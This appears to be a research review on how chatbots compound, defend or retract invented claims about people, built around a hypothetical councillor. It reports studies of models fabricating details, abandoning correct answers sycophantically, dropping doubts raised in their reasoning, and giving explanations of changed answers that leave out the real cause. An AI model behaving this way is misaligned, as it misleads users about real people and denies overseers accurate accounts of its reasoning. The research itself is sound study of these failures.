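These experiments may also overstate the effect, because the planted histories were far worse than most conversations. A person who asks a chatbot about a town councillor might ask four or five questions, not a hundred. With GPT-3.5, one or two absurd answers to unrelated questions made almost no difference. If a single false claim about Velling affects the next reply, it is more likely to do so through its content than by making the model less accurate in general.

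The larger difference is that every problem in these experiments had a right answer that the model could reach at least sometimes. The puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, and GPT-4 evidently had Hale's college stored in its parameters. None of the experiments scored "I don't know" as the correct response. A chatbot asked about Velling would have to say it doesn't know after already answering as if it did.

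This also limits what researchers can learn by asking the question separately. If a model has no information about Velling, its answer to "Did Nora Velling resign in 2009?" in a new conversation would be close to a guess, so a "yes" would not show that the earlier conversation had no influence. Researchers can therefore detect snowballing only when the model has the relevant facts, even if false text affects its answers about obscure people just as much.

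Someone like Hale would therefore be a good subject for a first multi-turn test. A researcher could plant a reply stating that he attended the University of Pennsylvania, then ask when he finished his studies there and who taught him. If the model names Bowdoin in a new conversation but gives dates and professors for Pennsylvania in this one, either the planted claim or the follow-up question that repeats it must be responsible. A follow-up that doesn't assume he attended Pennsylvania, such as "When did he graduate?", would help separate the two. The repeated wrong references in *HalluHard* are a natural example of something similar, but nobody planted or removed them to see what would change.

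## Does it matter that the model said it first, and does it give way when challenged?

The experiments with running totals and wrong drafts did not settle whether there is also a commitment effect, in which a claim influences the model more because the model itself made it.

### Six versions of one conversation

A researcher could separate this effect from the influence of the text itself by writing six versions of the same conversation about Nora Velling. The false claim that she resigned would appear in the chatbot's earlier message, in the user's message, or nowhere. The next question would either be neutral, such as "How did her time on the council end?", or assume the story is true, such as "What did the audit find?" The researcher would run each version many times and count the false details that depend on the resignation.

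Suppose the neutral question produces an average of one such detail when the story is absent, four when the user told it, and six when the chatbot told it. Having the story in the conversation then accounts for three extra details, and the commitment effect accounts for another two. To measure the effect of the wording, the researcher would compare the two questions in conversations without the story.

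The table shows what kind of evidence exists for each version.

| Where the false claim appears | Neutral follow-up | Follow-up that assumes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | City latitudes | Benchmarks of false presuppositions |
| In the model's message | City latitudes, exam questions, arithmetic | Uncontrolled conversations, such as those in *HalluHard* |
| In the user's message | Exam questions, arithmetic | Questions about images |

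No study appears to cover all six with the same questions, and none of this evidence comes from biographies.

Models also tend to defer to what users tell them, which complicates using the user's message as a comparison. If the chatbot accepts the resignation story partly to agree with the user, the commitment effect will look smaller than it is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) addresses this problem by keeping a false statement fixed and changing only the source that the prompt credits it to. Crediting the resignation story to a third party would address it in Velling's case.

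### Showing a model its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of the commitment effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city such as Ban Pa Sak. Then they asked it for a final answer, either leaving its first answer visible in the model's message or replacing it with "xx".

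The second prompt also included invented advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it, or was blank. The researchers asked Gemma 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of these conditions.

The table gives the percentage of final answers that differed from the first.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
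|---|---|---|
| Real cities, all kinds of advice | 32.5 | 13.1 |
| Real cities, opposing advice only | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Invented cities, with every latitude listed in the prompt | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| Real cities, first answer credited to another model | 31.3 | 33.2 |

When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its first answer if that answer was visible, but it changed about 12% of hidden answers, going by the averages. Only the answer's visibility differed between these two conditions, so it must have caused the difference. Across all conditions, showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

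Gemma might have been copying whatever answer was in its message. To check, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers and only 8.8% of its own, so it was evidently still using the question. However, Gemma can check whether a number is even. A chatbot with no information about Velling can't check the 2009 resignation, and might well leave it unchanged.

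Another possible explanation is that models favour what is written in the context over what they recall from training. The experiment with invented cities tested this by putting the latitudes in the context along with the first answer. The first answer still had about the same influence.

In the last experiment in the table, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed that answer about as often as it changed a hidden one. This is good evidence for a commitment effect, because Gemma's behavior depended on whose answer it was told it was seeing.

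This behaviour may make some sense, because a model that has no access to its reasons for choosing an answer could treat the choice itself as evidence that it had one. Kumaran and colleagues suggest something similar. That would be reasonable for a city whose location the model has partly learned, but unreliable for Velling's career, where the first answer was only a guess.

Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models have since replaced. They also tested Gemma on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that includes some about people, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence there too. This test is the closest the experiment comes to biography, but a user asking about a town councillor doesn't give the model four answers to choose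 from.

### The same error under two labels

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how a model responds to an error in its own message with how it responds to the same error in the user's. In one example, a request to add 1 and 1 is followed by the text "The answer is 3". The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message but stopped without correcting it when it was in its own.

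Tsui gave 14 open-weight models without private reasoning three sets of problems, from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, and measured what he calls the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's message ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error was the user's, but in only 28 when the error appeared to be its own, its blind spot would be 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, and small or negative for reasoning models.

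The models could evidently fix many of these errors, because the blind spot shrank by 89.3% when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's message. He attributes the blind spot to training examples in which the assistant almost never corrects itself. In five collections used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "wait", "however" or "hmm".

This comparison changes both whose message contains the error and where the model has to correct it. The model had to interrupt its own reply to correct its own error, but it could correct the user's error in a new message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two and claims an effect of "conversational role", not of authorship. When a user asks about Velling's audit, the false claim is in a finished message and the chatbot is starting a new one, so the blind spot may be smaller.

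The effect was also much smaller for errors that models had made themselves in mathematics and factual answers. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a minimum, since a model may not know enough to spot an error, whether it is presented as the model's or the user's. Invented details about private people are probably more like these errors than the planted ones, because the model usually doesn't know the correct details.

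A commitment effect could also make a model more sure of a claim. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put each possible answer to an exam question in either the assistant's or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. Six open-weight models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer was in the assistant's message, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, by 8 to 22 points.

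Most of those answers were wrong, because the researchers went through all four options for every question. The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but it added up to 135% to 243% when the user gave the answers and 198% to 315% when the assistant did. For at least one measure, the question's wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so whether the user or the assistant gave the answer may not explain the whole difference.

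### A weaker effect in newer models

Some models are more likely to adopt a position on a moral dilemma when the prompt calls it "your" previous answer. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) asked eight models to judge each dilemma on a seven-point scale, then showed them a position they had not chosen and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o moved to that position 91% of the time when the prompt called it GPT-4o's own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 2.5 showed the same general pattern.

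The effect was much weaker in the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer. GPT-5.4 adopted 12% of the positions that the prompt called its own, and crediting them to another AI lowered the rate by five points. The largest drop among the five was 27 points, for Qwen 3.7 Max. When the researchers varied the wording in a smaller test, most of the effect came from the word "your" in "your previous answer".

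After a model had adopted a planted position, the researchers gave it an argument for its original one. Seven of the eight models kept the planted position in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen 2.5 did so in 86%. How often they kept it no longer depended on whose answer it was said to be. By analogy, a commitment effect might make a chatbot more likely to build on the claim that Velling resigned without making it more likely to defend that claim against the council's minutes.

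This analogy is loose, though, because a dilemma has no correct answer. When Wang and Koch repeated a different experiment with 17 factual questions, the pattern they had found for moral judgments disappeared. They didn't repeat the experiment about whose answer it was with factual questions. GPT-5.2's bias on exam questions suggests that newer models can still favour their own factual answers, at least in how confident they are.

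These studies ask a model about the same point twice. Elaboration needs a first claim to affect the answer to a different question, which is what Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested with 22 open-weight models. He planted "Yes" or "No" as the answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked another question about chess. His measure, which he calls coupling, is

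log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after a planted "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a planted "No".

Across the models, the second answer moved in the same direction as the first (a positive result) in 12% to 100% of question pairs. For one small Qwen model, the share was 12% when the instructions described an opinion survey and 81% when they described a helpful assistant.

So an earlier "yes" doesn't generally make a model say "yes" again. The two answers can move in opposite directions and still be consistent, since a person who thinks chess is a sport may be less likely to call it mainly a hobby. Armstrong asked about activities, foods, animals and social groups. He never put the planted answer in the user's message, so his results show that a model's own answer can influence its answer to a different question, but not whether that influence depends on the answer being its own.

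### Questions that take the claim for granted

A false presupposition can be harder to spot than the one about the audit. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of loaded political questions, lists "again" and verbs such as "regret" as examples of words that can introduce one. "Does Velling regret resigning?" presupposes that Velling resigned, and answering either "yes" or "no" leaves that claim unchallenged.

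*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) scores a reply as correct only if it corrects the assumption, rejects it, or reframes the question. A reply that continues as if the assumption were true scores zero. "I don't know what the audit found" would be hard to classify, because it adds no new falsehood about Velling but could still leave a reader believing there was an audit.

*MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models easily handle simple false-premise questions that misled earlier ones, so its own questions require a model to connect several facts to detect the falsehood. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes earlier research in which models agreed with false health claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. "Was there an audit?" should therefore be safer than "What did the audit find?", and "Why did she ignore the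 audit?" should be the least safe of the three.

To reject a premise for a good reason, a model needs a fact that conflicts with it. It usually has one for questions about a famous event, but not for questions about Velling. Training a model to be suspicious of every assumption would make it reject true ones too. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking presuppositions poorly makes models worse at answering questions in general.

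A loaded question asked mid-conversation also differs from the same question asked on its own. If the chatbot has already described an audit, the user's premise agrees with the context, and a commitment effect would make the chatbot even less likely to reject it. This combination of a loaded question and the chatbot's own earlier claim matters most for compounding confabulation, but controlled studies have tested it least.

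### Asking again, expressing doubt and supplying an answer

A user can test a claim by asking for more detail or a source, asking "Are you sure?", or saying that the claim is wrong. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared several such messages using trivia and similar short questions. It separated what the user does, such as asking again or objecting, from any alternative answer the message contains.

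The alternative answer accounted for most of the effect. Across the main comparisons, models fixed at least four times as many errors when the user supplied the correct answer as when the user asked again or agreed with them. A plausible wrong answer also led models to abandon many correct ones. When the user wrote "I think that's wrong" without an alternative, models became more likely to change correct answers but fixed few wrong ones.

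Tran then looked at 81 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B that had survived one request to answer again.

| What came next | Errors that became correct answers |
|---|---|
| More requests to answer again | 2 of 81 |
| The same question in a new conversation | 0 of 81 |
| An option to decline | 0 of 81 |
| The correct answer from the user | 75% to 95%, depending on the wording |

These errors came back in new conversations without the model's earlier message, so that message wasn't what kept them in place. However, Tran selected errors that were already stable, and the story about Mark Walters disappeared when users started again.

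A test using biographies would also need to score declining differently. When given the option, the model declined to answer 94% of the questions it had persistently got wrong, which would be a good result for questions about Velling, but it also declined 62% of the questions it had been answering correctly.

These results cover cases where users ask for the same answer again. A user who makes a neutral request for detail, such as "Tell me more about the audit", isn't asking the chatbot to reconsider, so there is little reason to expect it to correct more errors.

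Tran didn't test requests for a source. Like a neutral request, the question "Where did you read that?" doesn't contradict the claim, and it assumes that a source exists. The fabricated sources in the court records and in *HalluHard* don't show how often a model would withdraw a claim if it had no source to give.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir (2026) tested how often two models give up an answer, right or wrong, because the user objects. After a model answered a trivia question, Aamir used one of four scripted challenges, from "Are you sure?" to an emotional appeal. Qwen2.5-1.5B replaced 41.8% of its correct answers with wrong ones, and Llama-3.2-1B replaced 43.1%. The same challenges turned only about 13% of wrong answers into correct ones.

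At those rates, challenging Qwen on 100 answers, half of them right, would turn about 21 right answers wrong and correct six or seven wrong ones, leaving about 36 right instead of 50. These models are very small, and larger ones may hold up better.

The most effective challenge also depends on the model. "Are you sure?" had more effect on Qwen than the emotional appeal did, while Llama responded more to the emotional appeal. Users therefore can't assume that a gentle question tests a model less than a forceful one.

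### How one model can be stubborn and pliable

In the experiment with city latitudes, when Gemma's first answer was visible, the model never changed it after blank advice but changed it 39.2% of the time after opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues explain this with two separate biases: the model is too confident when it can see its own answer, and it gives too much weight to contradiction.

They measured the second bias by comparing Gemma with an ideal reasoner. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability *p* of being right, and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the only other option. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the first answer is right should become

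*p*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount. At that rate, its confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice raised its confidence by only 1.1 times the ideal amount.

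When Gemma could see its earlier answer, opposing advice still had about twice the influence it should have had, after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing the answer. Gemma also responded to advice that carried no information, from an adviser who was right only half the time on a two-way choice. When its answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below 77%, it switched more than half the time.

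A chatbot could therefore elaborate on Velling's resignation for several replies and then drop the story at the first firm objection. A request like "Tell me more about the audit" gives it no reason to doubt the story, which its own earlier message seems to support. An objection like "She was on the council until 2014" contradicts the story and supplies another answer. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models defer too much to this kind of objection.

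The same deference could introduce a false claim. If the chatbot had correctly said that Velling served until 2014 and the user insisted that she resigned in 2009, the chatbot might adopt the user's version. Its own message would then contain a false claim that later answers could build on.

### Giving way without finding the error

A model can say "You're right, I apologise" without checking its answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models by repeatedly objecting to their answers over eight turns. In the most common type of failure among the stronger reasoners, the written reasoning stayed correct and still reached the right option, but the model changed its answer to a wrong one.

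Models also do the reverse, opening a reply by conceding to the user but keeping the correct answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) puts these replies in a separate category. It challenged models on multiple-choice questions and allowed them between 96 and 1,024 tokens to respond. Its main finding is that the length of the reply determines whether a challenge makes models sycophantic or self-correcting. A short apology is therefore weak evidence that the model has reconsidered.

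In *Who Flips?* (2026), models were more likely to abandon an answer when the user objected if their original reply was longer or contained more hedging. If models hedge more on claims they are likely to have wrong, giving way could be slight evidence that the original claim was false. But models often invent biographies without hedging.

How much a user learns from a chatbot's admission of error depends on how often the chatbot also withdraws true claims. Suppose half of its claims about Velling are false, and that when challenged it withdraws 60% of the false ones and 45% of the true ones. About 57% of the withdrawn claims will be false, compared with 50% of all its claims, so the user learns very little from the admission. If the chatbot withdrew only 5% of the true claims, about 92% of the withdrawn claims would be false.

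Even when a chatbot is right to admit an error, it may not identify everything it got wrong, as in Starbuck's account of Gemma. It could change the date of Velling's resignation from 2009 to 2011 without retracting the resignation itself, the audit or the mayor's quotation.

To test whether a chatbot gives way when challenged, a researcher could object to its true and false claims about the same person, using the same words each time and without supplying an alternative. If the chatbot apologises equally often for both, it is responding to the objection rather than the error. The researcher could then put each claim and objection in a user message in a new conversation, crediting the claim to someone else, to see whether the chatbot is more reluctant to give up its own claims.

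## When does a model take back a claim without being asked?

A user who believes the story about Nora Velling's resignation has no reason to object to it, so any correction has to come from the chatbot. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often models correct themselves without being asked and looked for the cause inside the models. Their questions are about real people, so they are closer to biography than most experiments on challenged answers, although each answer is only a name.

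### Wrong answers the model could have caught

Half of the test questions asked for someone with a particular profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other half named a celebrity's little-known parent and asked for that parent's child. Models often fail to name the child even when they can name the celebrity's parents, possibly because they learn a fact in only one direction.

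Yang and Jia collected wrong answers from each model and checked whether it had the facts to correct them. One wrong answer to the New York question was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model where Clinton was born and what her profession was. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it. For comparison, they included correct answers when the model got the check questions about that person right.

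They then put each answer back into the model's own message and let it continue writing. The model could stop there, add something about the person, or take the answer back. Another model judged whether the continuation contained an admission that the answer didn't fit the question, and its judgments matched human judgments on 77 of 80 examples.

A retraction didn't have to include the right answer, or even be accurate. In one example from the judge's instructions, a response to a question asking for a football manager born in Sydney names Guus Hiddink, then adds that he was born in Melbourne. This counts as a retraction because a birthplace of Melbourne would rule him out as an answer, even though he was born in the Netherlands. A chatbot could likewise take back one false claim about Velling by making another.

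### How often the models retracted

Two measures describe the results:

retraction recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers

retraction precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all answers retracted

A model with low recall fails to retract most of its errors, and one with low precision retracts many true claims. On the birthplace questions, the published rates imply that Llama 3.1 8B retracted 155 of 601 wrong answers and 17 of 601 correct ones. Its recall was therefore 25.8% (155 of 601 wrong answers), and its precision was 90.1% (155 of 172 retractions).

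| Model | Birthplace: recall (%) | Birthplace: precision (%) | Parent: recall (%) | Parent: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8 | 90.1 | 14.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2 | 88.2 | 2.9 | 96.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 88.2 |

Every model left at least 74% of its errors uncorrected, though it had the facts to catch all of them. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, did better on the birthplace questions, with 53.0% recall and similar precision.

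Small changes in wording had a large effect on recall. Llama 3.1 8B's recall rose from 26% to 46% when the question began "Can you name", and fell to 6% when the question used "Which" and added "Just name one". Putting an unrelated false statement about a politician's birthplace before the question raised recall to 47%. A single recall figure is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would behave with other questions.

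Because precision was high, an unprompted retraction in this test was good evidence of an error. But Yang and Jia left out answers that the model lacked the facts to check, which probably made retractions more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

### What the model's activations predict

A model might fail to correct an error because its activations register the error but its output doesn't mention it, or because nothing in its activations marks the answer as wrong at that moment. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations just after an answer. They trained it on 2,400 answers to trivia and science questions, half of them wrong. The probe's score measures how closely the activations resemble those that follow a correct answer. They call this the model's belief, meaning its momentary internal assessment that the statement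 is true.

On the questions about people, the probe was fairly poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. It was much better at predicting which answers the model would retract, even though the probe's training data contained no retractions. Just after the model gave a wrong name, its activations often looked as they would after a right one, and the model then did not retract the name. The same model gave the fact that contradicted its answer when asked about that fact directly.

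The models mostly failed to detect their errors, rather than detecting and hiding them. The facts were stored in their parameters but didn't affect the assessment when it was made.

A low belief score also differs from uncertainty, since a model can be unsure which politician to name without its activations indicating that its choice is wrong. The researchers tested three measures of uncertainty, based on how widely the model spread its probabilities and how much its answers varied over repeated attempts. These measures predicted retraction barely better than chance, scoring 0.505 to 0.533 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

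### Changing the belief

To test whether belief causes retraction, Yang and Jia changed it directly. For each layer of the model, they averaged the activations after correct answers (*h*⁺) and after incorrect ones (*h*⁻), and took the difference:

*v* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻

They then added or subtracted this difference at the last token of a new answer, with α setting the strength:

*h*′ = *h* ± α*v*

Subtracting it, which pushes the activations towards "incorrect", made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers. Adding it reduced retractions to almost none.

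The 70% includes correct answers. On the birthplace questions, Llama retracted 93% of its wrong answers after this push, but the published precision implies that it also retracted about 87% of its right ones. This is to be expected if the belief causes the retraction, because the researchers changed the belief in the same way whether or not the answer was true.

Che and Li found, when studying the "unknown name" feature, that steering can produce effects a feature doesn't have within its normal range, which is a reason for caution. Yang and Jia looked for the weakest setting that worked and still produced natural text. For Llama, this was 1.2 times the average difference at each of nine layers, which may add up to a larger change than ever occurs without steering.

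They also tried steering on 188 incorrect solutions Llama had given to school mathematics problems. Pushing the activations towards "incorrect" around the first mistake led to the right final answer in 37.8% of cases. Pushing them towards "correct" also did so in 17.6%, so simply disturbing the calculation may have fixed some of the problems. The 20-point difference is therefore better evidence than the 37.8% alone that belief matters for more than names.

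### From a low belief to a retraction

Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after it gives the name. Without steering, Llama stopped right after the name in 74% of the birthplace examples. This fell to 0.2% when the researchers steered it towards "incorrect" and rose to 99% when they steered it towards "correct". When the model continued, it tended to add facts such as the person's birthplace, which could expose the mismatch.

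Yang and Jia also forced the model to keep writing by adding "is" after the name. Without steering, this raised Llama's recall on the birthplace questions from 26% to 57%. It made no real difference on the parent questions, perhaps because a description of a celebrity is less likely to mention an obscure parent. Continuing isn't enough by itself, since Qwen stopped after fewer than 1% of its birthplace answers and still retracted only 11% of the wrong ones.

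A model's belief about whether its answer is correct also affects how it uses that answer in generating the next words. In a language model's attention mechanism, attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes, and value vectors carry the content it contributes. Steering towards "incorrect" increased the models' attention to the name they had just given and changed the value vectors.

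To compare the two, the researchers copied either the weights or the value vectors from a steered run into an unsteered one, with "is" added so that stopping played no part. These are Llama's recall figures:

| What the researchers copied | Birthplace recall (%) | Parent recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.4 | 14.3 |
| Attention weights | 59.4 | 15.7 |
| Value vectors | 97.8 | 55.7 |
| Full steering, for comparison | 97.2 | 82.3 |

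The information the name contributed therefore mattered far more than how much attention it got. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers copied attention weights from only 48 heads but value vectors from every layer. Qwen and OLMo showed the same pattern.

### What fine-tuning changes

Yang and Jia then fine-tuned the models, continuing their training on a small set of examples. Each example was a question and an answer, followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". Llama's recall rose from 26% to 85% on new birthplace questions and from 15% to 90% on new parent questions.

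On the birthplace questions, precision (the share of retracted answers that were wrong) fell from 90% to 78%. The fine-tuned model retracted about 508 of the 601 wrong answers, up from 155, but it also retracted about 142 correct answers, up from 17. On the parent questions, precision improved.

The original steering still worked on the fine-tuned models in both directions, and the original probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the belief more accurate and left its link to retraction in place, rather than simply teaching the models a new phrase. The researchers used separate training sets for the two kinds of question and tested each model on the kind it had trained on, so the results don't show whether a model trained on birthplaces would catch errors about careers. Other training methods raise the same problem of generalisation.

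Steering the model without fine-tuning it gave some of the same benefit. A second probe, trained on Llama's own right and wrong answers, classified each new answer as right or wrong, and the software used that result to steer the model. On the birthplace questions, recall reached 74% and precision was 81%. However, the probe was right only 82% of the time, even on the type of question it was trained for.

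### From one name to a conversation

The models in the main experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models because those often interrupt themselves with remarks like "Wait, no". Larger and newer models may retract more often, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama did.

Every retraction in the study also had to come immediately after the answer, in the same message. In a conversation about Velling, the false claim would be in a finished message, followed by a user's question. Like the added "is", that question makes the model write more about the claim. Whether the model then retracts may depend on which facts come up. Even a contradicting fact may not be enough, since GPT-4 wrote that John P. Hale had graduated from Bowdoin and still kept its wrong "yes".

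The more serious limit, which the snowballing experiments share, is that the test works only for people about whom a model has stored a fair amount of information. A model can't retract a claim about someone as obscure as Velling just by using its stored facts better. It would need to identify that it has no basis for the claim, and the probe wasn't trained to detect that.

### Taking back what depends on the claim

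Suppose the chatbot has claimed that Velling was the library's treasurer, that she took the post in 2003, and that she signed the accounts an auditor later criticised. It has also said, correctly, that she served on the council until 2014. If it withdraws the claim that she was treasurer, it must also withdraw the appointment date, and the claim that she signed the accounts is no longer supported. It should keep the claim about her time on the council, which doesn't depend on the others.

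Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested a simple form of this problem with ten open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question from evidence in the prompt. The user then withdrew part of the evidence and asked again. The remaining evidence still supported the original answer in only half of the cases.

There were four tasks:

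- In the selection task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The user then withdrew the priority.
- In the location task, the model read reports of people's movements and had to say where someone was. The user withdrew one report.
- The two logic tasks, FOLIO and ProofWriter, asked whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. The user withdrew one premise in FOLIO and three facts or rules in ProofWriter. If the support was gone, the right answer became "Unknown".

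The percentages below are average accuracy, with the models either answering directly or writing a brief reason first.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: with a reason | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Location | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
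| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On the selection task, all but one of the models started with a perfect score, but together they kept the right answer less than half the time when they answered directly. They often gave up the conclusion along with one of the reasons for it. Individual models ranged from 0.2% for OLMo 3 7B to 97.8% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's success on this easy task didn't carry over to the two logic tasks, where it scored only 40.8% and 28.2%.

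The models' written reasons show how they went wrong. In one selection problem, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models chose X, claiming that its score of 774 was the highest. They had evidently removed S from the contest instead of removing only its priority. In a ProofWriter problem, Qwen3-32B correctly reasoned that a statement could no longer be derived, then answered "False" instead of "Unknown".

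Both mistakes could occur in a biography. A chatbot that removes too much might withdraw Velling's years on the council along with her supposed job as treasurer. One that treats unsupported claims as false might say that she never signed any accounts, which it also has no basis for claiming. In a good retraction, the chatbot would say that it has no evidence about the accounts.

When the answer should have changed, the models did better on FOLIO after the withdrawal (81%) than on the original questions (63%), but they did badly when the answer should have stayed the same. This doesn't necessarily show careful revision, since answering "Unknown" after any withdrawal would produce the same pattern. In biography, that habit would often be useful because it would remove false details, though it would remove true ones too.

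Telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should not change. Fine-tuning on the right answers raised it by 32 to 53 points on the task used for training. Training on the selection task raised accuracy on the other tasks by 2 to 6 points.

Park and colleagues made the problem easier than it would be in a chat. The user specified exactly what to withdraw, the prompt contained the rules connecting evidence and conclusion, and the answers were a word or two. A chatbot that has written five paragraphs about Velling would have to work out which details depended on the treasurer story. None of this research tested whether a model that takes back its own invention also withdraws the details based on that invention without being asked. Testing this would require separately counting the dependent claims the model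 withdraws and the true claims it keeps.

### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

If the reasoning a model produces before answering casts doubt on a made-up claim, the user benefits only if the reply includes that doubt. Some evidence on this is available from 2026, mostly from questions about images and videos.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, showed models videos of simulated objects and asked about outcomes that the videos didn't reveal, so the right response was to decline. The researchers took about 100 invented answers from each of several models and checked whether the reasoning had expressed a doubt that the answer left out. This was most common in a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, where it happened in 24% of the answers checked.

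The same Qwen model also declined less often than its version without reasoning (71.7% compared with 82.3%) on one set of questions with false premises, such as questions about a ball of a colour that wasn't in the video. But reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline more often, by 4 to 13 percentage points. How a model learned to reason may therefore matter more than whether it reasons.

When a model expresses doubt in its reasoning, that may reflect lower internal confidence. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe to track how confident a model was in its final answer as it reasoned. The model reconsidered in 1.4% of steps when the probe showed high confidence from start to finish, and in 3.2% of steps otherwise. This fits Yang and Jia's finding that retractions follow an internal assessment, although reconsidering was rare in both cases.

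The final answer can lose this information. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested whether the spread of probabilities in a model's answer could reveal errors about what was in a picture. This worked well for Qwen3-VL without reasoning, which scored 0.899, but no better than chance for the reasoning version, which scored 0.492. Another model family kept more of the signal, scoring 0.716. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the signal fades because the answer becomes easy to predict from the preceding text as the reasoning settles on a conclusion. Confidence rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. Something similar may happen between turns of a conversation.

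Reasoning can also introduce the error. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) checked the facts in models' reasoning against the web. On one set of questions about named entities, 71.1% of the final answers were right when all those facts were correct, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Harder questions could account for some of this gap, because they make errors more likely in both the reasoning and the final answer.

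According to *PhantomBench*, reasoning models were more likely than others to decline when asked whether a made-up concept existed, but they invented more in response to other kinds of request. "Was there an audit?" may therefore be the safer question for these models too.

A user can't reliably recover a hidden doubt by asking about it afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed three models' answers by inserting hints into their reasoning. When asked why their answers had changed, the models failed to mention the more extreme hints over 90% of the time and gave unrelated explanations. Reading the reasoning directly also has limits. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that the reasoning is generated text and may not record the computation that produced the answer.

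Whether a model admits failure may also depend partly on chance differences in training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 separate times to combine four numbers to reach a target, rewarding only correct solutions. The model had already learned to report failed attempts. After training, the 20 versions solved a similar share of the problems, from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which did not affect the training objective, and the share of failures admitted still ranged from 19% to 85%.

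These models nearly always reached a point in the text where they could begin an admission, but often they didn't. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made admissions more frequent. Adding a message that the attempt had failed didn't make admissions more consistent. As with the added "is", the form of the text affected whether the model took something back.

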